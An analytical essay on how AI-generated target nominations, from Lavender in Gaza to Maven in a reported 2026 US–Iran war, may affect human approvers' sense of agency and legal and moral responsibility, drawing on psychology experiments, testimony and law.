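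Felt responsibility fell fairly consistently in the Belgian studies, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. The results come from a few small groups of mostly young people at one academy, and the same researchers made the task, collected the ratings and interpreted them. The cadets also worked alone, with no analyst who had already agreed with the software, no lawyer who had cleared the strike and no crew waiting to fire. The studies therefore can't show how the effect of a machine's advice combines with the effect of sharing responsibility with other people.

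Participants in all of these experiments knew that no one was being killed. Salatino and colleagues thought their radar screen was too schematic for cadets to picture what they were deciding, and the images in the later study only partly solve that problem. A cadet also loses nothing by moving a slider from 84 to 59, whereas an officer answering the same question after a real strike might have a career to protect.

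## What is known about people who approve real targets nominated by AI?

Journalists, officials and military investigators have described the work of people who approve real strikes. Their accounts cover what some approvers had to check, how long they took and, in a few sentences, how they saw their own part. The accounts include no ratings of agency or felt responsibility and no interval estimates, so we can't compare them directly with the results from the Brussels cadets.

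### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known testimony concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call. All six had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. +972 also shared their accounts with the Guardian.

According to these officers, Lavender compared Gaza's residents with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the groups' armed wings. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that roughly 90% belonged to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists of junior militants without examining the raw intelligence.

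A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women. After an estimate of the harm to civilians, the air force could bomb the target's home.

At that speed, 60 targets would take 20 minutes, so this step alone can't have filled B.'s day. Twenty seconds is also about as long as it takes to check whether someone is a man, so the short review mainly shows how little the army asked him to check, and he could have done it without being careless. On the army's own estimate, about six of those 60 people would not have belonged to Hamas's armed wing, and his check could not have caught any civilian men among them.

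The officers also said that they had to treat Lavender's output like an order. If so, they had less freedom than the Belgian cadets, who could ignore their software. Somebody in the chain of command had decided that officers should accept the machine's choices, and other people shouted at B.'s unit to bring more targets. If B. felt little ownership of the strikes, his superiors may have contributed more to that than the software did.

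### A stamp of approval

B. said that as a human he added only a stamp of approval. Abraham also reports that the officers treated the system's output "as if it were a human decision". These remarks are mostly about what the officers contributed, rather than how it felt to approve targets.

B. came closer to describing a feeling when he said that the machine worked coldly, which made it easier. He may have meant that he felt less like the author of the strikes, or that he was relieved not to rely on people's grief and anger. The second meaning fits the context better, because he had just said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there, himself included, had lost people on 7 October. He could have felt that relief and still felt fully responsible for choosing to rely on the machine.

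His use of "we" also makes it less clear that he felt detached. He said the air force came at five in the morning and bombed all the houses "we" had marked, and that "we" killed thousands of people. Soldiers often speak this way about their unit, and his words were translated, so this is weak evidence. Still, he seems to have included himself in the killing as a whole while claiming hardly any part in choosing each person.

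Another officer defended the policy, arguing that a junior militant wasn't worth an intelligence officer's time and that one had to accept the risk of attacking someone by mistake and live with it. He was also taking a kind of ownership, though of an error rate rather than a particular death. In this field's experiments, people answer questions about one key press or one block of trials, and none of those questions would distinguish an officer who felt responsible for the policy from one who felt responsible for each strike.

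### The army's denial

The Israeli army (IDF) told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. A spokesman added that the database was not a list of operatives eligible for attack. The news agency UPI (2024) questioned that distinction because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, which would in effect make a list of Hamas members a list of potential targets.

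*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an essay on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes the two accounts as "at least partially consonant". In both, software does the first sorting and a person approves the result, but the accounts differ on how much the person examines before approving it. The army described its directives, whereas the officers described what they did, and a unit under pressure can depart from a directive. However, the officers said that the army itself had approved the shortcut, which the army's answer contradicts.

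Another source gives some support to the officers' accounts. In 2023, an Israeli intelligence officer told the news site Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. He was also anonymous, and he might have known some of the six officers.

### How much weight can testimony bear?

The six officers are a small, self-selected group. Abraham told the American news programme Democracy Now! that his sources were "shocked by committing atrocities". Colleagues who felt no shock, or who thought they had checked their targets properly, had less reason to talk to him. Abraham also argues that AI-based warfare lets people escape accountability, so he may have been more inclined to print remarks about rubber stamps.

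An officer who calls himself a stamp criticises the army and also reduces his own share of the blame. The cadets had a weaker motive to play down their responsibility when they rated it. Anonymity removes some of the pressure to look good to the public, but it doesn't stop people from justifying their actions to themselves.

However, some of the testimony goes against the speakers' interests. B. admitted to approving dozens of killings a day after a check that he knew would miss many mistakes, and he had little apparent reason to invent this. Several officers also gave the same account of the procedure. Claims about what officers had to check are therefore more credible than inferences about their feelings, which nobody else could have observed.

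The officers also gave their accounts up to six months after the events, when they knew how many people had died and how others judged the war. That knowledge may have changed how much choice or doubt they remembered. The "20 seconds" is B.'s rounded recollection of something done many times, so it is less reliable than a time measured in a laboratory.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States used AI to find targets on a large scale in its 2026 war with Iran. Citing people familiar with the operations, Lyngaas reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that tools such as Claude, Anthropic's language model, sifted intelligence and flagged potential targets for commanders. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System and helped generate and rank targets.

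Michael Erik Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the 2025 bombing of Iran, said that Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, had built a system that could handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. The essay in War on the Rocks divides a day by a thousand strikes and gets about 86 seconds per decision. This figure is an average for the whole organisation, and nobody measured how long individual approvers took. Each team would have longer if several worked at once, and planners can prepare targets days ahead. But several people also have to look at each target, so some may have had far less than 86 seconds.

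Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions" and that humans make them. A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the human operator and the chain of command. Both statements are about who has the authority to decide and who answers for the result, so they may be true even of an approver who feels that she only passes targets along. Both officials would also be in serious trouble if they said anything else.

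Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. This concern is also separate from whether approvers feel they have made the decision.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. Bloomberg later reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. The school was less than a hundred yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter.

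Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation anonymously described its findings to Bloomberg, whose story ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Intelligence records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images showed walls separating it from the base by about 2017 and a painted playground in 2018. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it came out among those recommended for the first day.

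This doesn't establish that AI nominated the school. The mistaken classification was years old and in the records before Maven received them. The officials' account doesn't make clear whether software, planners or both put the site among the recommended targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

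The officials did say that some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Staff used to take hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven this took several minutes. Hegseth had also cut the command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the school.

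If the officials are right, some staff believed that the software had done a check that nobody had done. In the terms of the experiments on chains of command, they may have thought that this part of the decision belonged to someone or something else. But overreliance concerns what people checked, and people can rely on a tool too much while feeling fully in charge, as drivers who follow a satnav's wrong directions presumably do. The leaks contain nothing about how the person who approved the target felt, then or afterwards.

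The investigators may have something closer to that, because they interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon has not published the results. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. That article also lists overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, but it draws on the same Bloomberg investigation and doesn't confirm it independently. Even if the interviews are published, the service members gave them knowing that a wrong answer could end their careers.

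### People who felt the killing was theirs

Some former drone crew members have described guilt and distress over strikes they carried out from thousands of kilometres away. Psychologists call lasting distress of this kind moral injury when it comes from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something a person believes is deeply wrong. Drone crews are the usual counterexample to the idea that technology makes killing feel like somebody else's act, and their accounts suggest that distance does not always remove the feeling of having killed someone.

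Findings about drone crews are weaker evidence about people who approve targets, because the two groups see different things. A drone crew may follow one man for hours, watch him with his children, guide the missile and keep the camera on the site afterwards. An officer working through a list may see a name, a score and an address, and may be off duty by the time the bomb falls. According to Abraham's sources, the air force often struck at night, and nobody checked in real time whether the target was still in the house.

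Moral injury, like guilt, isn't a measure of agency, since people can suffer over events they couldn't control. Public accounts may also overrepresent troubled crews and discontented intelligence officers, because others have less reason to speak publicly.

An American infantry officer describes a position closer to the approver's, although no AI was involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He remembers his stomach dropping and immediately telling his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

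Ramos hadn't chosen the target or the evidence, and he didn't fire. He still said immediately that the decision was his, before an investigation or a lawyer could have influenced his answer. So accepting other people's information doesn't necessarily weaken an officer's sense that a decision is his own, at least when he hears the result over the radio within moments and knows the men it has hurt.

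However, he tells the story seventeen years later, in an article arguing that humans should keep control of lethal decisions, and the story suits his argument. The army also teaches officers to take responsibility for what their soldiers do. What he told his commander may have been a statement of duty, which an officer can make sincerely even if he felt he had no real choice.

### From the laboratory to the headquarters

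Approving real targets differs from approving the simulated strikes in ways that could strengthen or weaken the sense of agency. None of the experiments tested these differences on people doing the real job, so the last column below gives reasonable guesses.

| | Simulated strikes | Real approval | Possible effect on the approver's sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 45 decisions in a block | Dozens a day, in B.'s account | Weaker, if approving becomes routine |
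| Speed | Limits of 4 or 15 seconds in one study | About 20 seconds, in B.'s account | Weaker, if there is no time to weigh the target |
| Training | Mostly cadets | Often experienced staff | Unclear |
| Legal duty | None that matters outside the room | Possible investigation and punishment | Stronger, but with more reason to deny it |
| Seeing the result | A tone or an image | Live video, a later report or nothing | Stronger if the approver watches |
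| Other people | The participant decides alone | Analysts, lawyers and commanders take part | Weaker if the decision seems to be theirs |

B. spent longer on each target than cadets in the first Belgian study spent on their hard decisions, which averaged 4.6 seconds. The times are hard to compare, though, because the cadets could see everything relevant to the choice on one screen, whereas the evidence about a real person was in files that B. didn't have to open. Someone who has only a conclusion may need far more than the few seconds that might be enough for someone who has all the facts.

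Volume probably matters more, and it is what the experiments reproduce least well. A cadet finishes in an hour or so, before approving has become a habit. In a war, an approver might feel the first ten strikes keenly and the four hundredth hardly at all. Familiarity could also help, if officers learn which nominations to suspect and begin to reject them. B.'s job, as he described it, gave him little chance to learn this, because there was no procedure for finding out that he had approved a strike on a civilian.

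People who approve real targets are bound by law and risk punishment, which gives them more reason than cadets to think carefully but also makes it harder to get honest answers from them.

Seeing the result of an approval could change a person's sense of agency afterward. Captain Lind watches the vehicle burn four minutes after her approval, so she can connect the two. If she had approved forty addresses in one morning and read a summary the next day, she might not remember which ones she had hesitated over.

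An army could easily measure some of this by asking approvers a few anonymous questions at the end of a shift about targets nominated by software and targets found by people. The comparison would need care because, according to the officers, Lavender nominated junior militants in Gaza while intelligence staff kept their time for senior commanders. If approvers reported less ownership of the software's targets, it might only be because they thought those targets mattered less.

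## Does a weaker feeling of agency change conduct or responsibility?

Suppose an army surveyed the people who approve its strikes and found that they felt less ownership of a strike when software had nominated the target. That might matter because people who feel detached from their decisions make worse ones, or because they deserve less blame. The survey alone would settle neither claim, since the first needs evidence about behaviour and the second needs a moral or legal argument.

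### Felt agency and refusing harmful orders

People who don't feel that a harmful act is their own may have less reason to stop it. Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar (2024), in *When the brain says “No!”*, cite several studies in which people who no longer felt responsible for someone's pain showed less activity in brain regions linked to empathy and felt less guilt. If this also affects behaviour, we would expect people with a weaker sense of agency to refuse fewer harmful orders.

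Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama (2022), in *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context*, tested this with 144 students from Rwandan families, all born after the 1994 genocide. Half took part in Rwanda and half in Belgium. They took turns as agent and victim. A recorded voice told the agent to give a real shock on 64 trials and to withhold it on 32, but the researchers did not tell participants they had to obey.

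The students tested in Belgium refused 36% of the orders to give a shock, and those tested in Rwanda refused 4%. Students who felt more responsible refused more often, with a responsibility rating one standard deviation above average corresponding to about 0.27 standard deviations more refusals than average. Interval estimates did not predict refusal.

The result for interval estimates means very little. The researchers had to exclude the estimates of 78 of the 144 participants because those estimates did not rise reliably with the true delay. They also converted the rest into z-scores, which do not show who feels more agency overall, as in the comparison of military ranks.

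The result for felt responsibility is firmer, but it doesn't show that feeling responsible makes people refuse. Participants rated their responsibility only once, after the task. As Caspar and colleagues acknowledge, those who had given many shocks may have played down their responsibility to protect their self-image. Participants who refused more orders had also made more decisions of their own, so they could accurately rate themselves as more responsible. One group refused ten times as often as the other, yet the two did not differ detectably in how responsible they felt. Something else must explain the difference in refusals, possibly deference to authority, on which the students in Rwanda scored higher.

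In one version of the task, explicitly telling participants that they were free to decide made no detectable difference to how often they refused. This suggests that a formal right to reject nominations may not be enough.

In the Belgian comparison of cadets and civilians by Tricoche and colleagues, cadets who refused more often had shorter time estimates (r = −0.43), which the researchers interpret as a stronger sense of agency. This seems to support a link between binding and refusal. But participants' estimates were longer when they refused than when they obeyed, which would suggest that refusing felt less like their own act.

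The z-scores may explain this odd combination. Suppose every cadet estimates 400 ms when she obeys and 450 ms when she refuses. A cadet who refuses a tenth of the time averages 405 ms, so her estimates when obeying are 5 ms below her average. A cadet who refuses half the time averages 425 ms, so hers are 25 ms below. The second cadet would seem to have a stronger sense of agency when obeying, although both respond identically. If the researchers used estimates only from trials where cadets obeyed, as they did for ratings of the victim's pain, part of the correlation could be an artefact. When estimates were scored as plain errors in milliseconds, the correlation was weaker (r = −0.29) and the evidence for it was inconclusive (Bayes factor 1.7).

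Cadets' refusals were more closely related to how bad they felt about giving a shock than to how responsible they felt. Feeling bad had a correlation of 0.47 with refusal in one run of the task and 0.59 in the other, compared with about 0.3 for felt responsibility. This could matter for people who approve strikes, many of whom never see the people a strike will hit.

None of these studies tested a situation close to refusing an unlawful order in war. Caspar, who designed the task, wrote in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021) that she had little evidence that it reflects real-life obedience.

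### Automation and taking risks

In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) found that automation led people to take less risk in a laboratory game. Participants inflated a balloon on a screen. Each pump earned a little money but increased the risk that the balloon would burst and they would lose its earnings. They could stop at any time and keep the money. In contrast, some driving studies have found more dangerous behaviour after highly automated assistance.

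In the first experiment, 55 students either pressed a key for every pump or started the pumping and let the computer continue until they stopped it. On balloons that didn't burst, they averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer. The balloons burst at random points between the 2nd and 45th pump. If every point was equally likely, the most profitable plan was to stop at 22 or 23. The averages understate how far people meant to go because they leave out burst balloons, but automation probably made participants more cautious than was profitable.

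In the second experiment, the computer always did the pumping, and only the 43 participants' control over the start varied from trial to trial. They chose a key and when to press it, chose only the timing, pressed a specified key on cue, or watched the balloon start by itself. After each balloon, they rated their control over the inflation from 1 to 7. The average rating fell from 5.1 with the most freedom to 3.8 with none. The average number of pumps fell only slightly, from 21.7 when participants chose the timing to 20.5 when the balloon started by itself. The paper reports no significant difference in pumps between full freedom and any other setting, although full freedom gave by far the highest ratings.

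Chen and Zhang then used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of one thing on another into a part that runs through a third and a part that doesn't:

*total effect = direct effect + (effect of automation on agency × effect of agency on pumps)*

Each step of automation lowered agency ratings by about 0.45 points. At any given level of automation, each extra rating point went with roughly one more pump. Multiplying the two gives the reported indirect effect, 0.44 fewer pumps per step. Automation's direct effect on pumping was not significant, so the researchers conclude that the sense of agency fully explains why automation reduced risk-taking.

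Mediation analysis can show that data fit such a chain, but not that the chain is real. The researchers assigned the level of automation at random, so its effects on ratings and pumps are credible. They did not assign the sense of agency, which participants reported after each balloon. The analysis used only balloons that survived, where more pumps earned more money. People feel more in control after a success, as they did in the moving-dot experiment by Oishi and colleagues, so the extra pumps may have raised the ratings. The analysis also pooled all the trials from all participants. If bold people tend to pump more and also rate their control higher, pumps and ratings would be correlated even if a change in a person's sense of control never changed how much that person pumped.

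Experiments that try to change the feeling itself are better evidence. Chen and Zhang describe two. In Damen (2019), participants took more risks when feedback on their actions was immediate than when it was delayed. Karsh and colleagues (2021) found the same effect, but their participants didn't notice the delay, so it is unclear whether it changed how much agency they felt.

In the third experiment, 51 participants saw warnings about halfway to the balloon's bursting point on 80%, 50% or 20% of trials. With more reliable warnings, they reported more agency and averaged 37.4 pumps instead of 32.5. Chen and Zhang interpret this as more risk-taking, but the number of burst balloons did not change detectably. Participants may have pumped more because they had learned that warnings came at the halfway point and knew it was safe to continue for a while.

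The balloon game is weak evidence about strikes. The students risked a few coins of their own, whereas an approver risks other people's lives, and it isn't obvious which of her choices is the cautious one, since rejecting a real launcher may also lead to deaths. The game is still evidence against assuming that a weaker sense of agency always makes people reckless, and it suggests that a stronger one could make them bolder.

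### From the feeling to an excuse

A defence based on this research would argue that orders weaken the sense of agency, that people with a weaker sense of agency have less control over what they do, and that people deserve less blame for what they control less.

The second step, that a weaker feeling of agency makes orders harder to resist, is the weak one. The legal philosopher Brigaglia (2026), in *Obedience and control*, thinks the experiments on orders tacitly depend on it, since a weaker feeling would be no danger if people could resist just as easily. He suggests that if binding helps the brain recognise an act as its own, a person with weakened binding may find it harder to check the act against her values and stop it. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence on refusal doesn't establish it.

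Brigaglia also argues that the excuse would usually fail even if the hypothesis were true. He reasons that people who find it harder to examine an order can usually still do so, and that the law can still reasonably require it of them. He accepts that the research might one day help courts identify people whose control was so badly compromised that they deserve less punishment.

Excusing people solely because they felt less agency would also have strange results. Intentional binding, an indirect measure of the sense of agency, was weaker when people's actions lost them money. If the same holds for harm, people would have a better excuse the more harm they did. Someone who feels hardly anything when she approves her four hundredth strike would also have an excuse, though practice has not made her less responsible.

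The science writer Costandi (2016) reports in *Neuro Milgram* that the researchers who ran the 2016 experiments on orders argued that the law should shift its focus from people who obey orders to those who give them. Commanders choose the act and can stop it, which are good reasons for this shift, but the sense of agency is not, since giving orders did not detectably strengthen commanders' binding. If weak binding made those who obey less to blame, it would do the same for those who command, leaving nobody to answer for the harm.

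Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a superior's order relieves a person of criminal responsibility only if the person was legally obliged to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. None of these conditions concerns the person's sense of agency.

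Article 33's conditions do not include what the person felt. Captain Lind's software is not her superior, so the article would not help her if she had merely accepted its nomination. If her commander told her to treat the software's output as an order, as officers in Gaza said their army did, the commander's instruction would be the relevant order. A court would then ask whether she had to follow it, whether she knew that approving targets this way was unlawful, and whether that was obvious.

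Refusal in practice is harder than these conditions suggest, because armies also train people to obey promptly. Brigaglia thinks soldiers can't examine every order at length and shouldn't try. In his view, they should quickly recognise and carry out orders that look normal, and stop to think about the rest. He accepts that soldiers should be punished for obeying only when an order is manifestly criminal, but thinks doing the job well takes more than refusing such orders. An approver needs much the same skill, since most nominations may be routine and the approver has to notice the nominated launcher that looks slightly like a farm truck.

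Brigaglia hopes that training could restore the sense of agency of people who obey and so help them think critically. Tricoche and colleagues propose combining lessons on the duty to refuse unlawful orders with exercises that teach soldiers why refusing is psychologically difficult. Both ideas are sensible, but neither paper tested them. Better judgement would be a more useful goal for such training than a stronger sense of agency.

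### Blame without control

Approvers may also face the opposite injustice of being blamed for something they could not have prevented. Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023) warn in *Who is controlling whom?* that people who oversee AI could become "moral scapegoats" for its mistakes.

In one thought experiment, a drone is carrying a bomb towards a full stadium. Software chooses where to bring it down, and a human supervisor can confirm the site or pick another. The software chooses a park because few people are there, and the supervisor, in a hurry, accepts. The bomb kills children at a kindergarten's garden party. People will probably blame the supervisor, although she could hardly have second-guessed the software in the time she had.

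Christen and colleagues suggest reversing the roles, so that the person decides first and the software objects if it detects a likely mistake. The human would then clearly have made the choice. The proposal rests partly on one of their experiments. Participants watched the start of simulated moon landings and predicted whether each would succeed. They were right 68% of the time when a human was flying and 58% when an AI was. If AI mistakes are harder to foresee, people are poorly placed to supervise the AI.

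Having software check people's decisions also creates problems. An objection from software is itself a suggestion, and overriding it takes courage, because anyone who does so and turns out to be wrong will have ignored a warning. Christen and colleagues leave open when a human should be able to override the software's veto. People must also know whether the software is checking them. Some staff were reportedly mistaken about this before the strike on the school in Minab.

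Another response is to make commanders answer for whatever their machines do. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* points out that commanders remain legally accountable when they use AI, but that they can hardly exercise this responsibility meaningfully if the system produces targets faster than people can review them.

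Philosophers have raised further objections. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* gives the example of a drone that clears a room and decides in a split second that somebody in it is a combatant. Nobody on the team, including the commander, could reliably step in before it fires, so holding the commander fully responsible would be unfair. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* discusses two worries raised by the philosopher John Danaher: a strict rule may punish commanders who don't seem to deserve it, and it is hard to apply to fragmented organisations. In such organisations, the officers who approve a target, the contractor who wrote the software and the analyst who last updated a record may never have met.

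These objections are weaker for target nomination than for a drone that fires by itself, because an approver can usually stop the strike. Even if the objections hold, commanders can still be held responsible for what they did control, such as the number of targets they demanded and the checks they dropped.

### Feeling and control in four combinations

An approver's control depends on whether she can find out that a nomination is wrong, has time to do so, and can stop the strike by rejecting it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* sets a related standard for whole systems. At least one person who designs or deploys the system must be able to understand what it can do and what its use may cause, and must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account. Neither test mentions whether anyone feels in control, so the feeling and the control can come apart:

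| Feeling | Control | An approver in this position | Main danger | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Replays the video, has doubts and asks for another look | Too much confidence in her own judgement | Hers, shared with those who checked the target |
| High | Low | Confirms a prominent "your decision" prompt but can't open the evidence | Believes she has checked something she hasn't | Mostly with those who designed the procedure |
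| Low | High | Could open every file but feels she is only passing targets along | Doesn't use the control she has | Hers, whatever she feels |
| Low | Low | Has seconds per target and one thing to check | Mistakes go through, and she may still take the blame | Mostly with those who set the pace and the checks |

The last column is a moral judgement about typical cases, and details could change it. An approver with little control may still be at fault if she knew that the procedure was approving civilians as targets and said nothing. By his own account, the Israeli officer known as B. was close to the bottom row, and his word "stamp" described his job fairly accurately.

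Strengthening an approver's feeling of agency makes sense mainly when she has control and doesn't use it. A reminder that the decision is hers might prompt her to open the file. In the bottom row, the same reminder would not help her catch a mistake, and if the strike killed a family, it would make her more likely to accept blame that belonged largely to others, and to suffer for it.

An interface could easily strengthen the feeling of agency without giving people more control. Ueda's participants still felt in control when a computer corrected most of their errors. Designers could let approvers choose between two equivalent weapons, make them hold down a key for three seconds, or show them the strike immediately afterwards. Each might make the strike feel more like the approver's own act without making her more likely to notice that the target is a farm truck. If the balloon game results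 carry over, she might also take more risks.

In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, Johnson (2026) proposes to preserve people's capacity for moral judgement through override mechanisms, training for particular situations, and systems that help people judge how far to trust the software. All three could add real control, but an override does so only if the approver has enough time and information to know when to use it.

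Armies could test whether a new interface changes approvers' conduct or only their feeling of agency. They could mix nominations known to be wrong into a realistic exercise, randomly assign approvers to the old or new interface, and record each group's ratings of agency and how many of the wrong nominations it rejected. If the new interface raised the ratings but not the rejections, it would have changed only the feeling. The exercise would also need correct nominations, since an approver who rejected everything would catch every mistake.
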